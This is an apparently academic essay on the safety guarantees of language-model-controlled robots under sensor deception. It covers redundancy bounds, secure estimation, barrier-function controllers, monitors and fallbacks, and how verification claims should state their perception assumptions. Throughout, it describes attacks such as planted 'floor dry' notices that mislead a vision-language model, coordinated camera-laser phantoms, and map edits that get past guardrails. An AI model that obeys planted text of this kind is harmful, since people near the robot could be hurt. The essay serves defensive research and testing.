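To see why, suppose that two states both fit the readings, each on the assumption that at most q sensors are corrupted. Together, the two assumptions rule out at most 2q sensors. The remaining sensors fit both states, so if those sensors determine the state, the two states must be the same. If instead some set of p − 2q sensors cannot distinguish two states, the attacker can make q of the other 2q sensors report the false state while the last q report the true one, which leaves the robot with equally good evidence for both.

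When every sensor measures a fact directly, one remaining sensor is enough to determine it, so the robot needs 2q + 1 sensors to tolerate q corrupted ones. That means three sensors to tolerate one corrupted sensor, and five to tolerate two. Suppose three sensors measure the distance to a puddle, and at most one is corrupted. If they read 4, 4 and 9 metres, the distance is 4 metres, because at least one of the two matching sensors must be uncorrupted. If there are only two sensors, and they read 4 and 9 metres, no calculation can identify the false reading.

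Extra sensors help a robot tolerate corrupted readings only if they measure the right quantity. The robot can calculate its speed from successive position readings, but it cannot calculate its position from speed readings unless it knows where it started. To tolerate one corrupted sensor, it therefore needs three position sensors, and adding speed sensors does not reduce that number.

Detecting an attack takes fewer sensors than correcting it. According to *On Redundant Observability* (2018), a system that stays observable without any 2q of its sensors can detect up to 2q corrupted sensors but correct only q. If three sensors place the puddle at 9, 9 and 4 metres and at most one is corrupted, the puddle is 9 metres away, but if two could be corrupted, the readings show only that something is wrong. Like conformance in a perception contract, the limit on corrupted sensors is an assumption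 that the proof depends on and testing cannot establish.

R1, the rule against entering wet regions, does not require full recovery, because a false report of water cannot make the robot violate it. If the robot enters a region only when every moisture sensor reports "dry", q + 1 reliable sensors are enough, since at least one is uncorrupted and will report any water. However, a single corrupted sensor can then keep the robot out of a dry corridor. With 2q + 1 sensors and a majority rule, the attacker can neither send the robot into water nor keep it out of a dry region.

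### What noise changes

Real sensors disagree slightly even without an attack, so a difference between readings no longer proves that one has occurred. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) handles this with Kalman filters, a standard way to combine noisy readings with a model of how the system moves. The method runs one filter for each possible group of p − q sensors. Over a window of time, it compares the readings of each sensor in the group with the filter's predictions, and accepts the group if the differences are no larger than noise would explain.

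An accepted group can still contain a corrupted sensor, but *Secure State Estimation* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, shows why this does little harm when the state is a single number. With at least 2q + 1 sensors, every group of p − q includes an uncorrupted one. The estimate has to fit that sensor's readings, which keeps it close to the truth. Over a long enough window, the average error is almost certainly no worse than with the least informative group of p − q uncorrupted sensors. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because the attacker can set the readings of the sensors it controls to zero and leave the robot with only that group.

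A long window is a problem for a robot already approaching a puddle. The number of groups also grows quickly, from 3 when one of three sensors is corrupted to 6,435 when seven of fifteen are. Mishra and colleagues use a logic solver to shorten the search.

*Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (Ren, Mo and colleagues, 2019) proves that a much simpler method is optimal when identical sensors measure one unchanging quantity. Optimal here means that the chance of a large error shrinks as fast as possible as readings accumulate. The method averages each sensor's readings over time, discards the q highest and q lowest averages, and takes the mean of the rest. If five sensors average 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 9.0 and q is 1, the result is 4.1, whereas the ordinary mean is 5.04.

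A small false offset in a sensor's readings can do more damage than a large one. Ren and colleagues tested a more general estimator in a simulation with four sensors of different kinds, one of them corrupted. At one setting, the estimator eliminated the attack's effect when the false offset was 3 or more, but smaller offsets could still shift the estimate.

They also warn that their estimator fails if more than q sensors are corrupted, and that its error can become arbitrarily large if the set of corrupted sensors changes over time. A notice on a wall could easily change that set, because different cameras face it as the robot turns.

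With noise, the robot can at best keep its estimation error within some bound. Nakahira and Mo (2018), in *Attack-Resilient H2, H∞, and ℓ1 State Estimator*, prove that this is possible if and only if the system remains detectable after removing any 2q sensors, where q is the number the attacker can corrupt. Detectability is weaker than observability because it allows parts of the state to go unmeasured if they settle by themselves. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) extends the approach to nonlinear systems, and also assumes more than twice as many sensors as the attacker can corrupt.

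### Acting safely without knowing the state

A robot with too few sensors to identify its state may still be able to act safely. In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) consider a system with p sensors, up to q of which may be corrupted. They keep every state that fits the readings of at least p − q sensors and look for a command that is safe in all of them. For example, if two sensors place a puddle at 4 and 9 metres and one may be corrupted, both distances remain possible, but a speed slow enough to be safe with the puddle at 4 metres is also safe with it at 9.

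Their method uses control barrier functions. A guarantee against every possible attack requires that any p − 2q sensors determine the barrier function h, now and as the system moves, even if they don't determine the whole state. For example, the robot might not know its sideways position in the corridor but still know its distance from a puddle that covers the full width. The sensors therefore need to be redundant for the quantities in the safety rule but can be less redundant for others.

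This guarantee still needs more than 2q sensors. With two sensors and one possible corruption, the robot must check as it drives whether any single command is safe in every remaining state.

### Temporal-logic control with a list of possible attacks

*Abstraction-Free Control Synthesis to Satisfy Temporal Logic Constraints under Sensor Faults* (Niu, Li and Clark, 2022) extends this idea to rules over time. The rules resemble LTL, but their atomic statements concern the robot's estimate of its state and the uncertainty of that estimate. Instead of a number q, the designer supplies a list of fault patterns, each a set of sensors that might fail or be attacked together. The attacker chooses one pattern at the start and cannot switch, and the robot knows the list but not which pattern the attacker chose.

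The controller works as follows:

1. It uses an automaton for the rule to divide the mission into tasks, each of which is to reach one set of states while avoiding others.
2. For every fault pattern, it runs a separate Kalman filter that ignores the sensors in that pattern.
3. For each estimate close to a boundary, it calculates which motor commands satisfy two barrier conditions. One condition keeps the robot away from forbidden states, and the other brings it to its target in finite time. Both include a margin for estimation error.
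4. It chooses the command with the least effort among those that satisfy the conditions for all these estimates.

If such a command exists, the robot does not need to identify which sensors are corrupted. If none exists, some estimates conflict, and the controller must discard at least one of them.

Suppose the hospital robot gets its position from a laser scanner, radio beacons and markers on the floor. The list has two patterns, "laser corrupted" and "beacons corrupted", and an attacker has corrupted the laser. The filter that ignores the laser puts the robot 4 metres from the water. The filter that ignores the beacons still uses the laser, and gives 6 metres. If the designer has set a threshold of 1 metre for this pair, the estimates conflict because they differ by 2 metres. The controller then calculates a baseline that ignores both the laser and the beacons, which gives 4.1 metres. It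 discards any estimate more than half the threshold from the baseline, so it drops the 6-metre estimate and keeps the 4-metre one.

The filter for the true pattern passes this test if its estimate and the baseline are accurate enough, because neither uses a corrupted sensor. If the two are within half the threshold of each other, a conflicting estimate that is more than a full threshold from the filter's estimate must be more than half the threshold from the baseline. If conflicts remain after these comparisons, the controller discards the estimates that fit their own sensors' readings worst.

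This procedure needs sensors outside both patterns. When the list contains every possible set of q sensors, the same reasoning leads to the 2q condition.

### What the controller guarantees

Niu and colleagues state that the robot satisfies its rule with probability one under any listed attack pattern. This holds only if the filter for the true pattern always stays within a fixed error, the baselines are accurate enough, and a suitable command exists whenever the remaining estimates agree. If the filters meet their accuracy conditions with probability at least 1 − ε, the robot satisfies the rule with at least that probability. The guarantee does not cover attacks on a combination of sensors that is not on the list.

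The probability-one result in the 2022 paper also currently lacks a valid proof, because its proof relies on a false theorem about random motion from *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020). *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) disproves the theorem with the example of a particle that drifts at random along a line and must stay above zero. The particle meets the theorem's condition wherever it is above zero, yet it can still drift below. The 2023 paper does not mention the 2022 paper, but the 2022 proof cites the disproved theorem.

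So and colleagues give a corrected condition that ensures safety with probability one. However, as the system approaches the boundary, the condition requires the push away from it to grow without limit, which a motor with a maximum force cannot provide. A more realistic aim for a robot is to bound the probability of failure during a trip of limited length.

The case study used two simulated wheeled robots with seven sensors each. The robots had to visit three destinations and avoid a forbidden region while an attacker falsified one of the two sensors for horizontal position and one of the two for vertical position. The new controller met every requirement. A controller that trusted all the sensors entered the forbidden region, and one of its robots missed its first destination.

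That comparison shows the value of separate filters, but in only one scenario. Niu and colleagues do not say which fault patterns were on the list, which matters because each coordinate had only two position sensors. If the list had also included an attack on the other sensor in each pair, the baseline would have had no position sensors left.

The robots also had to keep their uncertainty below 0.9, and achieved 0.03. This figure comes mainly from the assumed noise and the motion model, so it can stay low even when a filter uses a corrupted sensor. A hospital should not treat low uncertainty as evidence that the sensor readings are true.

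In the later paper *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to represent the barrier function, which designers would otherwise have to find.

### An attacker who pushes the robot instead

In formal methods papers, guarantees of safety against "an adversary" often don't cover one who deceives sensors. *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Niu and Clark, 2019) considers an attacker who changes the robot's movements. It models this as a stochastic game, in which the controller and the attacker act at the same time and chance also affects the next state. The attacker knows the controller's strategy in advance, and the controller maximises the probability of satisfying an LTL formula against the attacker's best response.

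In one example, a delivery drone moves on a grid of 400 locations. Across eight starting points, its probability of completing the mission safely ranged from 49% to 90% when its controller allowed for the attacker, and from 17% to 61% when the controller did not.

Both players know the drone's true location throughout the game, and the labels in the formula depend on that location. For the hospital robot, this model would cover someone shoving the robot towards the water or interfering with its motor commands, but not someone making the robot believe the floor is dry. SafeTap's game has the same limitation.

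### One notice and three cameras

A hospital might fit its robot with three cameras and set q to 1, which appears to satisfy the 2q condition. Someone then tapes up a notice reading "floor dry, safe for robots" beside a wet patch. All three cameras capture the notice, and the vision-language model relies on it to report "dry" for each image. The majority rule works as designed but gives the wrong answer, because the single notice has corrupted all three sensors.

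The bound should therefore be on the number of independent failures the attacker can cause. Sensors that one action can corrupt together should count as one source, so three cameras facing the same wall are a single source of information about a claim written on it.

A designer can express this directly by listing "all cameras" as one fault pattern. But suppose the list also includes "moisture sensor", and the robot has no third way to detect water. If the cameras report "dry" and the moisture sensor reports "wet", the robot can satisfy R1 by staying out, but it cannot establish which report is false.

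The mathematics does not determine what value of q a hospital should use. Ren and colleagues suggest basing it on sensor quality or treating it as the level of resilience the designer is willing to pay for, but neither approach measures what an attacker can do.

### How well different sensors check each other

A trick that deceives one type of sensor is usually less likely to deceive another, but some attacks have deceived more than one type at once. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2021 study in which Cao and colleagues used 3D-printed objects to deceive a car's camera and laser scanner simultaneously, and a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues attacked camera, laser and radar together with a single object. *SoK* (2026), which catalogues attacks on self-driving cars, includes physical attacks on each type of sensor separately, such as metal foil that interferes with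 radar.

Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tested what happens when false evidence from two sensors agrees. Using 400 recorded driving scenes, he inserted an object into the camera images and a matching cluster of points into the laser data. In 85.5% of attempts, the attack deceived a model that combines data from both sensors. Agreement between sensors is therefore weak evidence that an object is real if one attacker can control both. Khan altered the data directly, so the result does not show how easily someone could carry out the attack on a road, which would require closely coordinating an infrared projector and a laser.

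A second sensor does not protect a robot whose software lets the camera dominate the combined result. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that attacks on the camera strongly affected a camera-radar system, while the radar attacks it tested had a limited effect. The paper recommends estimating each sensor's reliability separately, checking whether the sensors agree, and switching away from one that appears unreliable. It adds that earlier readings can help when a disagreement at one moment doesn't show which sensor is wrong.

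Such checks are possible only if another sensor measures the same fact. The options differ widely among the facts that the hospital robot uses.

| Fact from the camera | Possible independent check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Something is blocking the way | Laser scanner, radar or ultrasound | Can miss thin, flat or transparent objects |
| Distance to an object | Laser scanner or radar | Does not establish what the object is |
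| The robot's position | Wheel rotation, radio beacons or a laser map | Wheels slip, and corridors can look alike |
| This room is the pharmacy | The room's place on a stored map | Depends on the robot's position being correct |
| The floor is wet | Moisture sensor | Short range, so the warning may come late |
| Staff have cleared the pharmacy | The hospital's computer system | Nothing physical to measure |
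| A sign is genuine and current | The person or system that issued it | Nothing physical to measure |

Sensors that measure shape and distance are good at checking occupancy, distance and position, but they are of little use for detecting wetness because a thin film of water barely changes the measured distance to the floor. So a robot with a camera, a laser scanner and radar could still have only one source for wet(C).

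People decide what is permitted and what signs mean, so no combination of sensors can establish these facts. Five screens showing the same clearance record count as one source if they all draw on one database. The hospital therefore has to protect the record and authenticate anyone who changes it, which is a computer security problem that the 2q condition doesn't cover.

### Monitors and fallbacks

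When sources disagree and the robot cannot tell which is right, it needs a safe fallback. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes assured autonomy, in which a capable but complex controller runs only while a monitor can confirm that the system is operating in conditions where safety is enforceable. Otherwise, a simpler and better-understood controller takes over.

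Liu and colleagues point out that a monitor placed just before the motors can still stop a dangerous action after the defences for prompts, perception and planning have all failed. The monitor in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), for example, checks conditions before and after every action and halts the robot at any violation, and the planner cannot restart the robot. But like other guardrails, the monitor is only as reliable as its facts, which come from a snapshot of the scene.

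A monitor that responds to disagreement between independent sensors is more useful against deception, but it lets an attacker stop the robot by corrupting only one sensor. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting how often a monitor intervenes and how often the robot recovers, along with safety, task success and delay.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that an emergency stop can itself be dangerous, because a humanoid robot must keep balancing as it stops and may fall if it freezes. The paper trains a monitor in simulation to predict whether a given stopping controller could bring the robot safely to rest from its current state. The robot should then stay in states from which it can stop safely, since someone could press the emergency stop button at any time.

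A wheeled delivery robot will not fall over, but it can stop in the wrong place. If it halts on the wet patch, it goes on breaking R1 at every step, and a monitor that forbids further movement will keep it there. It could also block a fire exit or the path of a bed.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out a sequence of responses for when no proposed action is safe. The robot first tries to stop with a braking manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance. If that fails, it backs up to the last state where it had a safe action, then searches for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take control. The paper argues that developers should report how often robots use these responses as well as how often they collide, because a robot that stays safe by constantly stopping is not useful.

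Other fallbacks send the robot somewhere else. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) prepares possible destinations in advance and, after a monitor raises an alarm, plans a route that avoids places made dangerous by what is happening there, such as a burning roof. If the system judges those places from camera images, a false sign could mislead the fallback too. In Burbano and colleagues' simulations, a reassuring sign was enough to send a drone to a debris-covered roof.

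*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that one sensing failure can invalidate both the decision to allow an action and the assumptions behind the fallback. The hospital can reduce this risk by basing the fallback on different sensors. Suppose the robot is in corridor C, where the camera reports a dry floor but the moisture sensor detects water ahead. The robot could back out over floor that the moisture sensor has already scanned, using a laser scanner to check for people behind it. If the moisture sensor was wrong, backing out makes the delivery late. If the robot instead used the camera's map to plan its way out, the notice that led it into corridor C could also send it towards more water.

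## How a verification claim should state its assumptions about perception

Every guarantee for the hospital robot depends on a condition that its proof assumes, such as a limit on how often the camera misses water or on how many sensors an attacker controls. A hospital that reads "verified safe" in a brochure cannot tell which condition the proof assumed or whether anyone has tested it. Two arguments about software, both decades older than language-model-planned robots, show why the claim itself should state the condition.

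### What a proof of correctness compares

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which the system's designers had not foreseen. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof that the warning program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

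Programmers write both a program and its specification in terms of a simplified model of the part of the world that matters to them. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program satisfies the specification. The proof therefore compares two descriptions, and Smith proposed calling the result "relative consistency". If the designers' model omitted the moon, a proof could have succeeded without anyone thinking about the moon.

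Another of Smith's examples is closer to a forged notice. An operator mistakenly loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack onto a computer that then came into service as a replacement, and the staff briefly took the simulation for real data. A correct program would not have prevented this error, because it would have processed the tape as specified.

Smith also described how designers who want something they can prove may be tempted to avoid the problem by specifying what the machine does internally, such as raising a voltage, instead of the effect that people want, such as launching a missile only if an attack is real. RoboGuard's formulas have this form, because G ¬goto(corridor_C) bans a command, whereas the hospital cares where the robot actually goes.

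### The missing premise

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, gave engineers a way to write down what a proof assumes about the world. They separate the requirement R, which is a condition that the customer wants in the world, from the specification S, which describes what the machine does at its interface with the world. The environment properties E are facts about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does. The specification is good enough if

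E, S ⊢ R

where ⊢ means that R follows logically from the statements on the left. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. Engineers also call E domain knowledge or, more cautiously, domain assumptions.

Jackson and Zave's example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The machine receives a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, but none when someone enters, so it cannot enforce the requirement directly. It has to rely on facts about the turnstile: each entry follows a push, nobody can push a locked barrier, and at least 760 milliseconds pass between one push and the next. The machine can then meet the requirement by locking the barrier within 760 milliseconds of the push that uses up the last payment. If a worn barrier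 allows another push sooner than that, a visitor can get in free even though the software meets its specification.

Perception also belongs in E, the environment properties. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) lists as an environment property of a lift that the sensor at each floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it. He adds that the boundary between machine and environment depends on what a developer is building. The rest of the computer is environment for someone writing the core of an operating system. Likewise, the camera and the vision model are environment for someone building a guardrail, even though they sit on the same robot as the guardrail.

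With perception on the left, the argument for R1 becomes

E_rest, E_perception, S ⊢ R

- R: on the true trace, the robot is never in a wet region.
- S: the robot enters a region only if the latest report on its floor is "dry".
- E_perception: perception never reports a wet floor as dry.
- E_rest: the robot starts on the ward and identifies the next region correctly, and no floor becomes wet between the report and the robot's departure.

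This is the proof from the floor contract with all its premises stated. Without E_perception, R no longer follows, because a trip on which the camera misses the water satisfies S and E_rest but breaks R. An engineer can test any premise by deleting it and having a model checker search for a trace that satisfies the remaining premises but breaks R. If a complete search finds none, the premise is unnecessary.

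Jackson and Zave allow a specification to mention only things that the machine shares with its environment. The robot's software shares the report about the floor but not the wetness itself. If a designer writes wet(C) for both, the requirement and the specification look identical, and the assumption E_perception is left unstated. Using one symbol for the water and another for the report prevents this.

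Software alone cannot meet a requirement that depends on something the equipment cannot detect. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot identify who pressed the button or who left, so the customer has to change the equipment. A film of water that a robot's camera cannot detect poses a similar problem, which a better proof will not solve.

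### What to write down

A claim about a robot should contain enough for a reader to reconstruct the left-hand side of the formula and judge it:

- the trace on which the rule holds, perceived or true;
- for each proposition, the physical condition it stands for, the sensor or record that supplies it, and the direction of error that is dangerous;
- the range of scenes covered, with a plain yes or no on whether it includes text planted to mislead the robot;
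- the evidence that perception behaves as assumed across that range;
- whatever would detect a breach of the assumptions, and the robot's response;
- the risk that remains.

A physical condition such as "wet" needs a careful definition, because it is unclear whether a damp floor counts. Jackson recommends building descriptions only from things that people can recognise reliably, and gives the airline term "flight" as one that looks simple but isn't, since a cancelled flight may or may not still be a flight. The definition of "wet" has to come from something other than the sensor under test, such as a cleaner's inspection or a separate instrument. If a designer defined "wet" as "the moisture sensor reads above 5", E_perception would be true by definition, and the proof would establish nothing about whether the floor is slippery.

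Naming the source of a rule's inputs can also show which rules are ready for a strong proof. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) presents FEARL, a design that separates images and instructions from a short list of readings with well-defined meanings, such as laser distances and the robot's position. Its designers reason that a robot may need vision and language to choose which object to approach, but can judge from distance alone whether moving forward would cause a collision. A collision rule can therefore use laser distances, which a printed notice does not affect. R2 cannot be checked this way, because no distance or position establishes that staff have cleared the pharmacy.

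### The hospital's claim

Suppose the hospital fits one moisture sensor in front of the wheels and another behind them. The front sensor covers only the next metre of floor, so it cannot be used to check that all of corridor C is dry before the robot enters. The hospital has to divide its floors into one-metre sections and restate R1 as "the robot is never in a wet section". The robot may now enter corridor C while there is water at the far end, which the original rule forbade. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, and they would not know to do so if the claim had not named the sensor.

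| Proposition | Source | Dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| This section is wet | Front moisture sensor; the camera and signs can add water but not remove it | Missed water |
| The robot is in this section | Laser map, checked against wheel rotation | Wrong section |
| The pharmacy is cleared | The hospital's computer system | False clearance |
| The robot is in the pharmacy | Laser map, checked against wheel rotation | Missed entry, or an arrival that never happened |

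The last row lists two dangerous errors because the safety rules and the delivery use the proposition in opposite ways. *Physical AI* separates a robot's estimates from confirmed outcomes and points out that a closed gripper does not prove the robot is holding anything. By the same reasoning, the hospital should record a delivery when a pharmacist scans the medicines, not when the map places the robot in the pharmacy.

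The rest of the claim might read as follows, with invented test results:

*The revised R1 and R2 hold on the true trace if the sources in the table make none of the dangerous errors, no section becomes wet after the robot has scanned it, and no clearance lapses while the robot is inside. The claim covers every floor in the building, in any light, with any writing on the walls, including writing meant to mislead the robot. It does not cover tampering with the sensors or the clearance record. In 600 passes over wet sections, spread across all floor types, the front sensor missed none. If the rear sensor finds water that the front one missed, the robot backs out over scanned floor, and staff test both sensors before the next trip.*

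The rear sensor finds the water only after the robot has reached it, so it cannot prevent the first violation, but it can stop the fault from recurring unnoticed. If both sensors miss the water, nothing detects the violation, and the claim should include that possibility in the remaining risk.

The hospital can estimate part of the remaining risk. With no misses in 600 independent passes, it can be 95% confident that the front sensor misses fewer than 0.5% of wet sections like those tested. If the robot approaches a wet section 100 times a year, that allows an average of up to one violation every two years. An attacker can increase the number of violations without touching a sensor, by using a false "wet floor" sign to turn the robot away from a dry corridor and towards a wet one. If that happened on each of 2,000 trips a year, the same miss rate would allow an average of up to ten violations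 a year. The hospital has no comparable estimate for a forged clearance, so it should enter "not estimated" for that risk rather than a guess.

### RoboGuard and SafeTap in the same form

RoboGuard's theorem promises a safe control plan whatever the planner proposes. With its assumptions included, the claim would be:

*For any proposed plan, the commands that RoboGuard passes on satisfy the formula that a language model wrote from the robot's current map. People nearby are protected only if the map shows every relevant hazard in the right place, the model writes the right bans, and the robot's route respects them as well as its commands do. The reported attack rates come from tests in which nobody altered the map or planted text in the scene.*

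Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on the map, but they don't state it in the theorem, so it is easily lost when others cite the result. For example, *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, summarises RoboGuard as cutting unsafe executions from over 90% to under 2.5%. The sentence mentions that RoboGuard ties its rules to the world model, but not that RoboGuard was given a correct world model in the tests behind those figures.

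Rodríguez and Sánchez describe the combination of language model and shield in SafeTap as "correct-by-construction with respect to the specification", regardless of how the environment evolves. A fuller version is:

*For any command, the robot's actions satisfy the rules on the sequence of sensor readings, as long as those readings stay within any limits that the rules place on the environment. The rules hold on the real ground only if the sensors never report a condition as milder than it is, such as slippery ground as flat, and each action has the effect that its code describes. The evidence is a simulation with correct readings, so it covers neither sensor noise nor deception.*

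Rodríguez and Sánchez give perception uncertainty as one reason for not synthesising a complete controller, since a small finite model cannot represent it faithfully. They instead build a shield and leave the driving to a person or a language model, but the guarantee comes from the shield, which is still subject to perception uncertainty.

### Tests that could support the claim

To check whether R1 holds on the true trace, someone has to record that trace with instruments the robot doesn't use. In a hospital, a technician with a moisture meter could check the floor before and after each trip. The same automaton can then check both logs. The most important result is the share of trips that passed on the perceived trace but broke the rule on the true one. The share of refused trips that would have been safe measures how often refusals were unnecessary.

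A simulator makes the true trace easy to record, but this helps only if the guardrail has to work from simulated images or sensor signals. Testers could make a small change to SafeTap's simulation, giving the shield a corrupted copy of the terrain bits while counting violations on the actual terrain. Smith's objection would still apply, because a simulation is built from a model and cannot test whether that model matches the world. If simulated water is shinier than real water on vinyl, a good score is evidence about simulated water. Smith regarded a proof as at best extra insurance on top of experience in the real setting.

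A test report also has to define what counts as a violation. In SafeTap's test with strange commands, the rough-terrain robot without a shield had an average speed level of 12.6 out of 15, and Rodríguez and Sánchez recorded 41 unsafe events in 40,000 steps. The ground in their simulation should be slippery about a quarter of the time, so a robot that kept to speed 3 on slippery ground could not have averaged more than about 12, even at full speed everywhere else. The robot must therefore have broken that limit on roughly 2,000 steps or more. Either the limit was not among the rules tested, or the unsafe events were not counted by step. Readers need to know which before they can compare "zero violations" across systems.

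Testers should also let the attacker alter the world model, which the attackers in RoboGuard's tests could only read. Editing the map directly, for example by deleting the water or adding text to a room's description, measures how often a false fact in the map leads to a violation. Putting printed signs in front of a real camera measures how often an attacker can get the false fact into the map. The probability of a violation is approximately the product of the two rates. Suppose a sign removes the water from the map in 40% of attempts. If the map is the guardrail's only source and the planner then always takes corridor C, the robot drives into the water in 40% of attempts. If the guardrail also requires a "dry" reading from a moisture sensor that misses water 0.5% of the time, the figure is 0.2%.

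A designer can use the polarity of each proposition to choose the edits. For example, inventing extra puddles will not produce a false pass of R1. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader starting point by matching types of attack to the assumptions they violate. Jailbreaks violate the assumption that the robot's goals reflect what its user wants, conflicting images and words violate the assumption that its senses agree, and rearranged surroundings violate the assumption that its interaction with the environment is stable. A forged notice can violate more than one of these assumptions, so testers should try it against each.

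Failure rates from ordinary trips do not apply to attack tests, because an attacker who fails 300 times may have learned what will work on the next attempt. The report should instead describe what the attackers knew, what they could change, and how long they had.

### Whether a guardrail may assume its facts

A guardrail developer could object that most of this is someone else's job. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for dividing the work. It proposes keeping the guardrail separate from the models it supervises, with no shared parameters or training objectives and as little shared training data as possible. Specialised modules within the guardrail would each handle a different kind of failure, so that engineers could verify or replace one without retraining the rest. One module would assess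 whether perception is trustworthy, for example by comparing it with extra sensors. The module that limits the robot's movements could then properly assume that the facts it receives are correct.

*Safe-ROS* (2025) verifies a separate safety function because nobody can guarantee how perception or learned controllers will behave under all conditions. The safety function should keep its properties even if other components behave unpredictably, but it protects against false reports only if it gets its facts from a source other than the perception system.

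Ma and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that safe layers do not guarantee a safe robot, because individually safe actions can be dangerous in combination. Small errors in perception also grow as they pass through planning and control, often with no record of how uncertain the original estimate was. They call checking a plan once before execution "fundamentally insufficient" because the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another. Smith had also argued for judging computers together with the people who use them, because nothing is gained by proving that one part is sound when the whole is flawed.

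Ma and colleagues go too far as a matter of logic, because guarantees do combine when one component's guarantee establishes what another's proof assumes. If the perception team can show that some conditions E′ imply E_perception, then E′ can replace E_perception in the formula for R1, and the guardrail's proof needs no changes. In practice, nobody proves that implication. The guardrail's developer assumes that perception is accurate, the camera's supplier assumes that nobody plants false signs, and the hospital assumes that one of them has dealt with the risk of deception.

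Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the modular argument has its own weakness. If the guardrail and the planner both use large language or vision models, they may share training data and fail on the same inputs. For example, a second vision model that checks the first may accept the same forged notice. Kim and colleagues call for ways to measure this dependence and also describe safety as a property of the whole system.

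Requiring a formal proof of the whole robot would leave hospitals with no proof at all, because there is no formal specification of how every wet floor looks to a camera. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (2024) also found that guarantees for perception needed much more work. It is reasonable to let a guardrail's developer assume that perception is correct, as long as the developer publishes that assumption, and to call a robot safe only when someone has supported the assumption. The claim that a robot is safe will have to combine proof with test results and engineering judgement.

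### Safety cases and ISO 21448

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The argument starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on a proof, a test or a stated assumption. For a learned perception component, developers use the system's hazards to set requirements, such as a maximum rate of missed pedestrians at a given distance. They must then justify the training data, test on separate data and show that conditions in use match those in the tests. In the hospital's safety case, E_perception would be one of the smaller claims, supported in part by the 600 passes. The case would include a requirement about planted text only if the hazard analysis included a person who wants to mislead the robot.

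The standard closest to the robot's problem is ISO 21448, published in 2022, on the safety of the intended functionality of road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when the design, sensors or algorithms are inadequate for the situation, even though nothing has broken. A hospital equivalent is a camera that works as built but misses a thin layer of water. Developers must identify triggering conditions, which are circumstances, such as glare, that can cause dangerous behaviour, and test the vehicle's response to them. They must also look for hazardous scenarios they have not yet considered and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by the vehicle's users.

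ISO 21448 mostly does not cover deliberate deception, because it excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles. If a hospital divided the work in the same way, its safety engineers would handle a "wet floor" sign left standing after the floor has dried, and its security engineers would handle someone who breaks into the clearance database. Neither group might handle the forged "floor dry" notice, because a safety engineer may set it aside as an attack, while a security engineer may find no compromised software, network or account. Ma and colleagues observe that attacks through the physical surroundings bypass digital defences entirely, so the hospital should name the team responsible for them.
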